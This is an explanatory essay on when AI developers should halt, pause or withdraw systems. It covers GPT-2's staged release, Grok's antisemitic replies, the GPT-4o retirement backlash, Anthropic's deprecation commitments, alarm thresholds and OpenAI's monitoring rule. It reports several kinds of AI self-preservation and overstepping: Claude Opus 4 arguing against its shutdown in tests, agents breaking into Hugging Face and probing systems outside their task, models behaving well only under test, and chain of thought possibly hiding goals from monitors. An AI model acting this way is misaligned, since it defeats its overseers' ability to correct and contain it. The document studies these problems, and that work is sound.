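Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics who worked on language reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can't continue sustainably unless researchers consider how people will misuse what they release.

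OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, which gave it a chance to stop at each one. It began with a model 8% of the full size, released one about a quarter of the full size in May, and had released one about half the size by August. It released the full model in November. Between releases, it shared the larger models with outside researchers and looked for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* explained that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the half-size model, could still change its plan to release the full one.

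OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported what the company had learned by November:

- Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the half-size model 6.72 and the quarter-size model 6.07. The small difference between the two largest made OpenAI more willing to release the full version.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, by training it further on texts from four ideologies.
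- OpenAI's detection software recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company did not consider accurate enough to use alone.
- OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

Withholding GPT-2 entirely would have prevented its misuse, but no one would have learned whether people were inclined to misuse the smaller versions. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI considered both staged release and its research partnerships worth repeating.

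Staged release can fail, however. Before publishing its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, Stability AI offered access to it on the company's own computers. The model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The choice of early users can also distort the results, because testers may soften their criticism if they fear losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets a model early.

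A more basic limitation is that staged release was designed to limit misuse by people. If one user in a million is malicious, a developer greatly reduces the danger by starting with a hundred users it trusts. But an agent could leave its sandbox even if its only user is trustworthy. A developer worried about the missing file would do better to stage the agent's permissions, for example by allowing it a few harmless tools before internet access.

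### False alarm or successful precaution

People who favour waiting often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. But when a feared harm does not occur, it may be because there was no danger or because the precaution worked. One way to find out which is to look at what happened where the precaution was absent or had ended.

For GPT-2, this evidence mostly suggests a false alarm. The half-size model was public by August, and people found its text nearly as credible as the full model's, yet OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November. Three months is a short time, but the full model was freely available after that. Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's announcement, looked back on the episode five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that all the misuses the announcement listed did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later. The most disruptive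 use, mass-producing low-grade content to make money, was not on OpenAI's list.

The warning was therefore roughly right about language models in general but wrong about how soon GPT-2 would cause harm and how much. Clark concludes that people who understand a technology may foresee what it will do but are poor at judging when, at what scale and how severely. He also regrets that OpenAI did not run more experiments to support its claims. It had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had run no experiment on impersonation.

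Clark thinks the precaution may even have backfired. Other groups soon released models of similar strength, and he suspects that some of them wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He also thinks nobody could have held the technology back for long, because the cost of training such a model fell more than a hundredfold in five years. That is a strong objection to withholding a model indefinitely, but a weaker one to a nine-month delay meant to allow time for research.

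The same check is harder to apply when a precaution stays in place. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards from the start. If nobody uses that model to make a biological weapon, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the safeguards prevented it or the model couldn't have helped enough anyway. Neither people who favour waiting nor people who favour halting can therefore count every case without harm as support for their view.

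### When one error could be very large

Trial and error works only if people can recover from the error, an objection Wildavsky knew well. Wildavsky's *Trial Without Error* (1979), written a few days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor, argued that the accident had not refuted his view that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. He wrote that accidents show that risk is part of life. This is a reasonable reply for an accident that engineers can learn from, but it does not help with a disaster that leaves no one able to learn.

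In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. This is close to the rule for ruin that Taleb and colleagues proposed, so the remaining disagreement is largely about how many situations carry that risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe without warning, because an organisation will not let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more power. A system's faults would therefore tend to cause small errors before large ones.

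This reply assumes that a system's conduct in minor tasks predicts its conduct in major ones. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining the inside of a model, using other AI systems to detect deception, and strengthening the computers and institutions that a misbehaving model would have to get past. How well this answers the objection depends on whether detection keeps up with the models, and nobody can know that in advance. The reply also assumes that minor tasks have minor consequences, but the model that posted on GitHub reached the outside world from an internal evaluation.

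They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth, until more measurements resolved the question. The comparison supports collecting more evidence, but astronomers can watch an asteroid without affecting its path, while a developer that watches a running agent is also letting it act. To investigate the most dangerous possibilities safely, the developer may have to stop the agent.

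Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for stopping some systems immediately. In their own example, they expect the robot's owners to respond with "immediate shutdown and redesign". By the same reasoning, a developer that found its agent had left the sandbox should stop it at once, even if the agent had done no damage. The developer would need more evidence to stop a model that had merely scored well on a test of dangerous abilities, particularly if it could release that model to a few trusted users first.

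## The case for care with the intervention itself

A developer might have good reason to shut a system down at once, like the owners of Narayanan and Kapoor's robot, but still be slow to redesign it. People who urge care with the intervention itself think that overriding a system can cause harm even when the warning was right. They believe a developer must justify a hasty fix or withdrawal, just as it must justify carrying on.

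People who urge care in halting or changing a running system give four reasons. A change may have side effects, a repair may destroy the evidence of what went wrong, people may depend on the system, and the system may conceivably have interests of its own. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others, and they don't all count against the same interventions.

### Side effects

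Suppose the developer in the invented case responds to the missing file by adding a line to the agent's standing instructions that tells it never to use anything the testers did not supply. Adding the line would take a minute, but it might stop the agent from installing ordinary software that a repair needs, or make it give up on jobs it used to finish. The developer can't predict these effects just by reading the line, because a model's response to an instruction also depends on its other instructions and on what the user has written.

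In July 2025, a few such lines changed the behavior of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies to people on the social network X who write "@grok" in a post. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports the company's explanation. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into the bot and accidentally added a set of old instructions. The underlying language model stayed the same. By the next day Grok was posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without prompting, and at one point it called itself "MechaHitler".

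Staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, ran experiments to find out which of the added instructions mattered, and settled on three. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending people who are "politically correct", another to reflect a post's tone and context in its reply, and the third to answer like a human and keep things engaging. The instructions about tone and engagement would be unremarkable in most chatbots, but a bot that matches the tone of a thread full of hate speech will produce more hate speech.

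xAI switched the bot off on X at 3:13 pm, about 16 hours after the update. It deleted the added instructions, simulated the threads that had set Grok off to check that the fault had gone, and added new monitoring and pre-release checks. By then the posts had caused trouble in several countries. Associated Press' *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* (2025) reports that Poland's digital minister planned to refer Grok to the European Commission and that a Turkish court had ordered a ban. The Turkish order was apparently narrower than that. According to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025), the court blocked some of the content that Grok had shared.

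The company's explanation may also be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. If that instruction contributed, deleting the accidental ones fixed only part of the problem. Either way, a few sentences were enough to change how the bot behaved across a social network.

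Deleting the instructions did not undo all of their effects. A week later, Willison (2025) relayed xAI's further explanation that its new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" joke. xAI then adjusted the instructions again.

The Grok failure is good evidence that small changes can have large effects, but it is not an argument against halting. The harmful change was accidental and unrelated to any warning sign, and a halt ended the harm. xAI reported that switching off the bot affected none of its other services. If anything, the company should have switched it off in the morning and run its experiments afterwards.

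The xAI case is evidence against improvised repairs. A developer that rewrites instructions in the last week before a release could easily add another line that looks as harmless as the one about tone. Retraining can also go wrong, as it did in April 2025 when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o too flattering. Faults from retraining are harder to trace because nobody can remove the effects of training one at a time, as xAI could with its instructions.

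### Lost understanding

The developer could also wipe the sandbox and start again, but that would destroy the evidence of how the agent got the file. In July 2026, a rebuild during the Hugging Face episode similarly erased messages that OpenAI's agents had left.

Retraining creates a different problem. Suppose the developer trains the agent until it reports the missing file in every test. The agent may have learned to stay inside the sandbox always, or only when it recognises a test. Its test scores would be the same either way. Researchers have found that training can stop a model from showing an unwanted behaviour in tests while leaving the cause in place. The danger would then remain, but the developer would no longer see the behaviour that revealed it, which is arguably worse than making no repair.

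Most of this loss is avoidable. Before changing anything, a developer can save the model, its instructions, the logs and the contents of the sandbox. It should preferably freeze the sandbox before closing it, because whatever a program holds in memory is lost when the program stops. xAI could identify the three instructions because it still had the faulty set to experiment with. If it had deleted the whole set, Grok would probably have behaved just as well the next day, but the company would have known less about what to avoid in future.

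Even if a developer keeps its own copy of a model, outside researchers may lose access to it. In February 2026 OpenAI removed the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from its API, the service that lets outside programmers use its models. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had not supplied a fixed copy of that version, and that the newest fixed copy of GPT-4o dated from November 2024. Anyone who wants to test how the later version treated its users presumably needs OpenAI's help. This matters because people disagree sharply about whether that model helped or harmed its users.

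### People who rely on the system

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count. On 7 August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT the same day. Existing GPT-4o conversations now opened in GPT-5. About 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI gave no notice period. He explained that GPT-5 was partly meant to spare people a confusing menu of models, so the withdrawal was a product decision and not an emergency.

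Users began protesting within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 8 August to bring the model back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes him admitting that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work "was a mistake".

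Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English #keep4o posts on X from those days. About 13% described practical dependence. One person had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its loss without notice a huge blow. About 27% expressed attachment, often as if to a friend. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% appealed to users' rights, compared with 15% of the rest. Lai concludes that how a company makes such a change can matter as much as the change itself. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why committed protesters objected but not how many users agreed.

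OpenAI tried again the following year, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that its newer models offered more warmth and more control over style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given the size of the service, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

The second withdrawal brought more protest, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that activity peaked around the February retirement. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* (2026) mentions a petition with more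 than 20,000 signatures.

The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, when 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) described a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the model for download as an archive. By then, OpenAI had scheduled the oldest API version to end on 23 October. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API entirely. Publishing the model would help the people who miss it, but it is the only option that OpenAI could never reverse.

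There may have been a strong case for withdrawing GPT-4o sooner. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes nearly a dozen lawsuits claiming that the model drew users into delusions or self-harm, several alleging wrongful death. According to one family's suit, a 40-year-old man told the chatbot how relieved he was when GPT-4o came back in August 2025, and later killed himself after it had encouraged him. These allegations don't establish what the model caused, but if they are right, bringing it back did serious harm.

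*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays another researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its removal. Strong attachment could therefore be a sign of danger, which makes the number of protesters a poor guide to whether OpenAI should have kept the model. People's dependence on the model may be the reason to withdraw it, but it also makes a sudden withdrawal more painful.

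The protests do support giving users notice and helping them move to something else. A developer can give notice only when it can safely delay the change, but OpenAI had no emergency in August 2025 that justified acting so quickly.

OpenAI also tried something between keeping GPT-4o and removing it. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model partway through a conversation on a sensitive or emotional subject, whichever model the user had chosen. GPT-4o remained available for everything else, but users still disliked this routing. Wu counted 4,540 posts mainly about routing and similar adjustments to the model's behaviour, and 3,861 mainly about the arrangements for removing and replacing it. A narrow intervention may do less harm than a withdrawal, but people can feel deceived if they discover it on their own.

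Agents create a more practical difficulty, because a halt can leave a task half done. If an agent is moving a company's customer accounts from an old database to a new one and the developer halts it after 4,000 of 10,000, some customers may appear in both databases and others in neither. Staff then have to sort this out before they can safely take orders. Developers can reduce the damage by building agents to work in steps that either finish or cancel completely, and by stopping them between steps when it is safe to wait. If an agent is attacking somebody else's computers, developers should stop it in the middle of a step, even though people will have to clean up afterwards. OpenAI's Control Room can risk cutting off a job within seconds partly because the jobs are the company's own research, whereas leaving a customer's job unfinished could hurt people who had nothing to do with the decision.

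### The system's possible interests

The remaining reason for care is the most speculative. Some people think an AI system might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, in which case retiring or altering it could wrong the system itself.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* listed four drawbacks of retiring a model. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Retirement also poses a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own shutdown and replacement, especially when the new model did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but misbehaved when the scenario left it no ethical option. The fourth drawback, which Anthropic raises "most speculatively", is the possible harm to models' welfare, since they might have morally relevant preferences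 or experiences.

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released or used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models, though it does not promise to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had come to value a particular model, and Anthropic acted on both requests.

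Anthropic does not keep every old model in service, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, which *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes as the first retirement to follow the full process. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi called Anthropic's deprecation commitments excellent first steps and more than he had seen from any other AI company, but he wanted it to find ways to keep old models available.

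There is no agreed test for whether a model has experiences. A model that has learned from human writing might well object to its own end whether or not it had experiences, so what it tells an interviewer is weak evidence. But Anthropic's commitments can be justified without strong evidence, because storing a model costs little and deleting one is permanent, as developing the land is in Fisher's model.

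The safety argument does not depend on models having experiences, since a model could resist replacement without them. Anthropic's main answer is to train models to take replacement more calmly, and it hopes that gentler retirements will also help. But if a model's objections could delay a necessary halt, the developer would be giving it a reason to object. Developers can largely avoid this problem by recording a model's preferences without promising to follow them.

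For a developer with a worrying test result, this ground comes down to saving a copy before changing anything.

### Pausing before repairing

People who favour an early halt can accept nearly all of this. Side effects come from changing a system, and a pause leaves the model as it was. A pause also preserves the evidence if the developer saves the sandbox's state, and it causes the model no permanent loss. These arguments are therefore reasons to choose a reversible pause over a rushed modification, but seldom reasons to let a dangerous system run.

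In the invented case, the developer would freeze the one agent and its sandbox, save copies, and leave the instructions and the model alone until it knew where the file had come from. If it still didn't know at the end of the week, it would postpone the release. Quickly retraining the model to meet the release date would be the worst choice, because the developer would release a barely tested model with a fault it didn't understand.

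The reply works less well when people rely on the service, because then the pause itself does harm. If a hospital uses an agent to pass urgent test results to doctors, an afternoon's halt could injure a patient, and restarting the saved model would not undo the injury. A rollback may be better than a halt in such cases. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days partly because it had never stopped running the model for API customers. If a rollback isn't possible, the developer might leave the agent able to read and report but not to act, or keep it running under close watch while staff take over the work.

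A pause can also be the wrong choice once the developer knows the cause. After xAI traced the replies to the added instructions, it could delete those instructions and test this small change on the threads that had gone wrong. Keeping Grok off for another month would have added little safety.

Occasionally a developer should let a dangerous system keep running for a while, but only if stopping it would hurt people immediately, no substitute is ready, and the danger is unlikely to do worse damage before one is. An agent that may already have left its sandbox would rarely qualify, because the developer can't put a limit on what it might do in the meantime. A flawed chatbot that people rely on is more likely to qualify, since a few weeks of added safeguards and clear notice might harm its users less than an overnight shutdown. Developers can make such cases rarer by arranging a fallback before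 anyone depends on the system.

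## How sure a developer must be before halting

A developer usually has to decide how to respond to a warning sign before it knows whether the danger is real. People who would halt early and people who would wait both accept that developers will sometimes decide wrongly, but they disagree about how probable the danger must be to justify a halt. Simple arithmetic narrows that disagreement considerably but doesn't settle it, because AI developers mostly don't have the figures they would need.

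### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is the study of how people and instruments tell a real signal from background noise. Besides misses and false alarms, it includes two kinds of correct answer: hits, where a dangerous system triggers an alert, and correct rejections, where a safe system doesn't.

Suppose a monitor gives every agent run a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the developer chooses the score that triggers an alert. Dangerous runs score higher on average, but the scores overlap. An agent that tries several passwords because a tester mistyped the right one might score 60, while an agent that is slowly and carefully breaking into another machine might score 50. A threshold of 70 would flag neither, and any threshold low enough to catch the intruder would also flag the harmless agent. Lowering the threshold reduces missed dangerous runs but increases false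 alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors requires a better monitor, whose scores for safe and dangerous runs overlap less.

The two kinds of error in American tornado warnings, missed tornadoes and false alarms, first fell together and then moved in opposite directions. Brooks and Correia (2018) studied the record from 1986 to 2016 in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*. Over roughly the first 15 years, the share of tornadoes that had a warning before they began rose from about a quarter to about two thirds, while the share of warnings that proved false slowly fell. Since both errors became rarer, forecasters must have become better at recognising tornadoes. From 2012, false alarms fell further, but the share of tornadoes with advance warning also fell, from 70% in 2011 to 50% in 2016.

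Brooks and Correia conclude that the weather service had started to care more about avoiding false alarms. They infer this from the warnings rather than from a stated policy, but a higher threshold for issuing warnings would produce the pattern they found, with fewer false alarms and more misses. The increase in misses was clearest among weak tornadoes, so it probably did less harm than the number suggests. Counting an AI monitor's misses can mislead in the same way, because missing ten agents that copy a test answer is less harmful than missing one that breaks into a hospital.

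Developers can better detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. However, researchers worry that changes in how developers train models could remove this advantage.

### The bar for a halt

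Where to set the alarm level depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given the alert. Let C be the cost of halting, and L the loss that a halt would avert if the danger is real. A developer that halts pays C. A developer that carries on loses nothing if the system is safe and L if it isn't, which comes to p × L on average. Halting is therefore the cheaper choice when

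p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

To justify a halt, the probability must exceed C / L. If a halt takes up one day of work and would avert a loss worth 50 days, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%.

This quantifies the argument from unequal stakes. The worse the harm is compared with the halt, the less sure the developer needs to be. It can equally support waiting, because the developer must be surer when a halt has large downsides or would achieve little. Since C depends on the intervention, a developer needs several thresholds, with a much lower one for cutting off one agent's internet access than for cancelling a release.

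The rule simplifies a good deal. L includes only the harm that a halt would prevent, which may be much less than the total harm at stake. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers who build on its models, warns that an agent may have completed an action before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo it. If half the harm is done by the time the developer halts, L is half as large and the threshold for halting is twice as high.

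The formula also counts the cost of every halt, including justified ones. Arguably, a developer facing a real danger would have to stop eventually anyway, so only needless halts should count as a cost. The threshold then becomes C / (C + L). This barely lowers it when the averted loss is 50 times the cost of a halt (from 2% to 1.96%), but lowers it from 20% to about 17% when the loss is five times the cost.

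Averaging treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 1. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss would want a lower bar for halting, and so might one whose mistakes would harm outsiders. The formula also works only if L is finite. Taleb and colleagues count ruin as infinitely bad, which lowers the bar to zero, so any real chance of ruin is enough to justify halting.

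Finally, the formula covers only two options, halting and carrying on, and assumes that each decision is independent of the others. In practice, the developer can investigate further before deciding, and a false alarm may affect how staff treat later alerts.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer runs 100,000 agent tasks, of which 100 are dangerous. Its monitor catches 99% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones.

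| | Dangerous runs | Safe runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 hits | 999 false alarms | 1,098 |
| No alert | 1 miss | 98,901 correct rejections | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The monitor gives the right answer for 99% of runs, but only 99 of its 1,098 alerts, or 9%, are real. Safe runs outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so a 1% error rate on safe runs produces about ten false alarms for every real one. In the formula, p is this 9%. A manager who hears that the monitor is "99% accurate" could easily take p to be 99%, and an engineer who has just dealt with ten false alarms in a row could take it to be nearly zero.

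An alert means a 9% chance of danger. If a halt would avert a loss 50 times its cost, halting is justified when that chance is above 2%, so the developer should halt at each alert. If the averted loss is only five times the cost, the threshold is 20%, and halting at each alert is worse than having no monitor. Measured in units of one halt's cost, the total would be 1,103, with 1,098 from halts and 5 from the one dangerous run the monitor missed, compared with 500 for ignoring every alert. But a 9% chance of danger is still a good reason to look further, so in this case the developer should check before deciding whether to halt.

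Suppose the developer adds a second check that is independent of the first and passes 95% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones. About 94 real alerts and 10 false ones remain, so an alert that passes both checks is real about 90% of the time, well above either threshold. But the second check also wrongly rejects about five real alerts, raising the number of misses from one to about six.

The second check is worth using if the alerts it dismisses are less likely to be real than the developer's threshold for halting. About 0.5% of the 994 alerts it dismisses are real. A developer whose averted loss is 50 times the cost of a halt has a threshold of 2%, so it can let those runs continue. It should ignore the second check and halt at every alert only if the loss is more than about 200 times the cost.

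The order of stopping and checking also matters. When the possible loss is large, the developer can stop the run at the first alert, check the alert, and restart the run if the check finds nothing wrong. This pause lasts only as long as the check, so it is usually much less disruptive than a full halt. When the possible loss is small, the developer can leave the run going during the check, provided the check can finish before an agent could do much damage.

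This assumes that the checks make different mistakes. Suppose an oddity in the sandbox causes half the false alarms and triggers both checks. About 504 false alarms would then pass both checks instead of 10, and only 16% of the alerts that passed would be real, which is below the 20% bar. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought could easily share a weakness like this. They could also share blind spots, in which case a dangerous run that got past one would probably get past the other.

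### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity unless they can determine "conclusively" within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert about it is a false positive. These alerts come from OpenAI's existing monitoring system, which works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts all three teams.

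OpenAI requires the monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol, one of its 2026 models, has tools. For the more capable Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

The rule moves the burden of proof from the person who wants to stop a run to the person who wants to continue it. Usually, a run continues unless someone persuades colleagues that the danger is real. On 27 June 2026, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run stops unless someone shows by the deadline that the alert is false. The deadline matters as much as the burden of proof, because without it the agent could keep running for days during an inconclusive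 investigation.

In the formula's terms, OpenAI has set a low threshold for pausing but hasn't given a figure. If "conclusively" means 99% sure, staff should pause whenever the chance of real danger is above 1%. That is reasonable if the loss a pause prevents is at least 100 times the loss it causes. This ratio seems quite plausible when a pause stops one research job and the danger is an intrusion into another company. It would be harder to defend if each alert stopped all of OpenAI's training.

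The rule still leaves a lot to judgement. The 30 minutes start only after the monitoring system classifies an event as a likely violation of a critical boundary, so strange conduct that is hard to classify may never trigger the rule. Staff decide what counts as conclusive and whether to pause one run or every run of the same model. The rule also doesn't specify when the activity may restart. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes ending an experiment as an "option" for the staff who respond to an alert. It adds that the company is still building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

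Time is another limitation. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting the activity, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. Staff therefore check first, within a time limit. If an agent may already have left its sandbox, it would be better to pause it immediately and investigate afterwards, as the worked example suggests for large losses. Staff can presumably do this, since the half hour is only a deadline.

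The evidence staff rely on may mislead them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others which found that a model's chain of thought doesn't always reflect its real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in their chain of thought. Even so, an innocent explanation in the model's reasoning shouldn't be enough to clear an alert. Staff would need evidence the model couldn't have written, such as network records showing that no data left the sandbox.

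OpenAI has offered one piece of evidence that its monitor works. It claims in the incident report that the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If so, the monitor would have caught the case that mattered most, but so would a monitor that sent an alert about every run. OpenAI didn't give a false-alarm rate when it announced the rule, and without one nobody outside the company can work out how often an alert means real danger.

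### Whether people stop heeding alarms

The 30-minute rule will work only if staff investigate the fiftieth alert as carefully as the first. People who would wait for stronger evidence fear that staff won't. Researchers in other fields have studied for decades whether repeated false alarms make people less careful, and their findings are more mixed than the fable of the boy who cried wolf would suggest.

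About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested whether false alarms lead to more deaths and injuries. They compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the country with different shares of false alarms, controlling for factors such as tornado strength and how far in advance the warning came. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference between areas), they found 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

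The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* links false alarms to deaths in the tornadoes of 2011. Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false, and a forecaster who worked through that season has no doubt that the false alarms killed people. The National Weather Service came to a similar conclusion about Joplin, Missouri.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. In the summer of 2016, they asked 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states whether they had taken action after a warning, and used postcodes to match the answers with each county's record of false alarms over the previous five years. Neither the share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had protected themselves. People also had little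 idea how accurate their local warnings were. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, possibly because people who follow the warnings closely also notice more of the mistakes.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, while Lim and colleagues relied on what people remembered doing. In Lim and colleagues' study, warnings were false 87% or 88% of the time in the average respondent's county, so too few people may have had accurate warnings for a good comparison. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways that Simmons and Sutter couldn't measure, such as how well people can shelter.

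A survey of 804 people by Trainor and colleagues (2015) falls somewhere in between. As Lim and colleagues describe it, the actual share of a county's warnings that were false alarms helped predict whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. People may therefore respond to a poor record without being aware of it, which would make the effect hard to find by asking them. Lim and colleagues also cite research in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced trust in the weather service. A developer that raises its threshold for an alarm to protect its credibility could therefore lose credibility by missing real problems.

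Hospitals are probably a closer comparison, because the same few people receive one alarm after another. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites studies in which intensive-care patients averaged 950 to 987 alarms a day, or about 40 an hour. Staff can become so used to alarms that they respond less, which is called "alarm fatigue". *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that intensive-care nurses dealt effectively with 39% of alarms before they received a training manual and 47% afterwards. Before they had the manual, they silenced, ignored or belatedly answered the other alarms, or switched them off without looking for the cause.

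Those figures show that trained professionals can fail to respond properly to most of their alarms, and that instruction helps only modestly. False alarms may not have been the cause, since overwork could have the same effect, but the researchers cite earlier work that found the number of false and nuisance alarms to be a major influence on how quickly staff respond.

AI developers have some advantages over both groups. An engineer who traces a false alarm to a badly built test can fix the test, whereas a resident who shelters from a tornado that never comes can't improve the forecast. A developer's staff can also see the evidence behind an alert. But these advantages depend on there not being too many alerts. If the developer in the worked example ran its 100,000 tasks in a day, its first monitor would send about 46 alerts an hour, slightly more than the intensive-care patients' monitors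 did. The second check would reduce this to about one every 14 minutes. If each alert took 30 minutes to investigate, the teams would still have about two investigations open at any moment, and might well start declaring alerts false to keep up.

### Missing numbers

The answer in the worked example depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all runs that are dangerous. With 100 dangerous runs in 100,000, an alert was real 9% of the time. With 10 dangerous runs, the same monitor's alerts would be real 1% of the time, and the developer shouldn't halt at each one even if halting a dangerous run averts a loss 50 times the cost of halting. With 1,000 dangerous runs, half the alerts would be real, and the developer should halt even if the averted loss is only five times the cost. A tenfold error in the base rate can therefore reverse the decision in either direction.

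AI developers can easily make a mistake of that size, partly because there is no single base rate. OpenAI measured how readily a model would attack computer systems outside its assigned task during ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit security flaws. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of an OpenAI product instead of a bare research set-up. A developer who measures the rate in one setting may therefore learn almost nothing about the rate in another.

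The rate of misbehaviour also depends on how difficult the task is. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. During the evaluations in July, agents set up an unauthorised message board to help one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join in. Rates can also change while a developer is training a model. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model most responsible for the breach, it found that improper probing of the surrounding computer systems had increased during the run, so a rate measured in the first week would have been too low by the last week.

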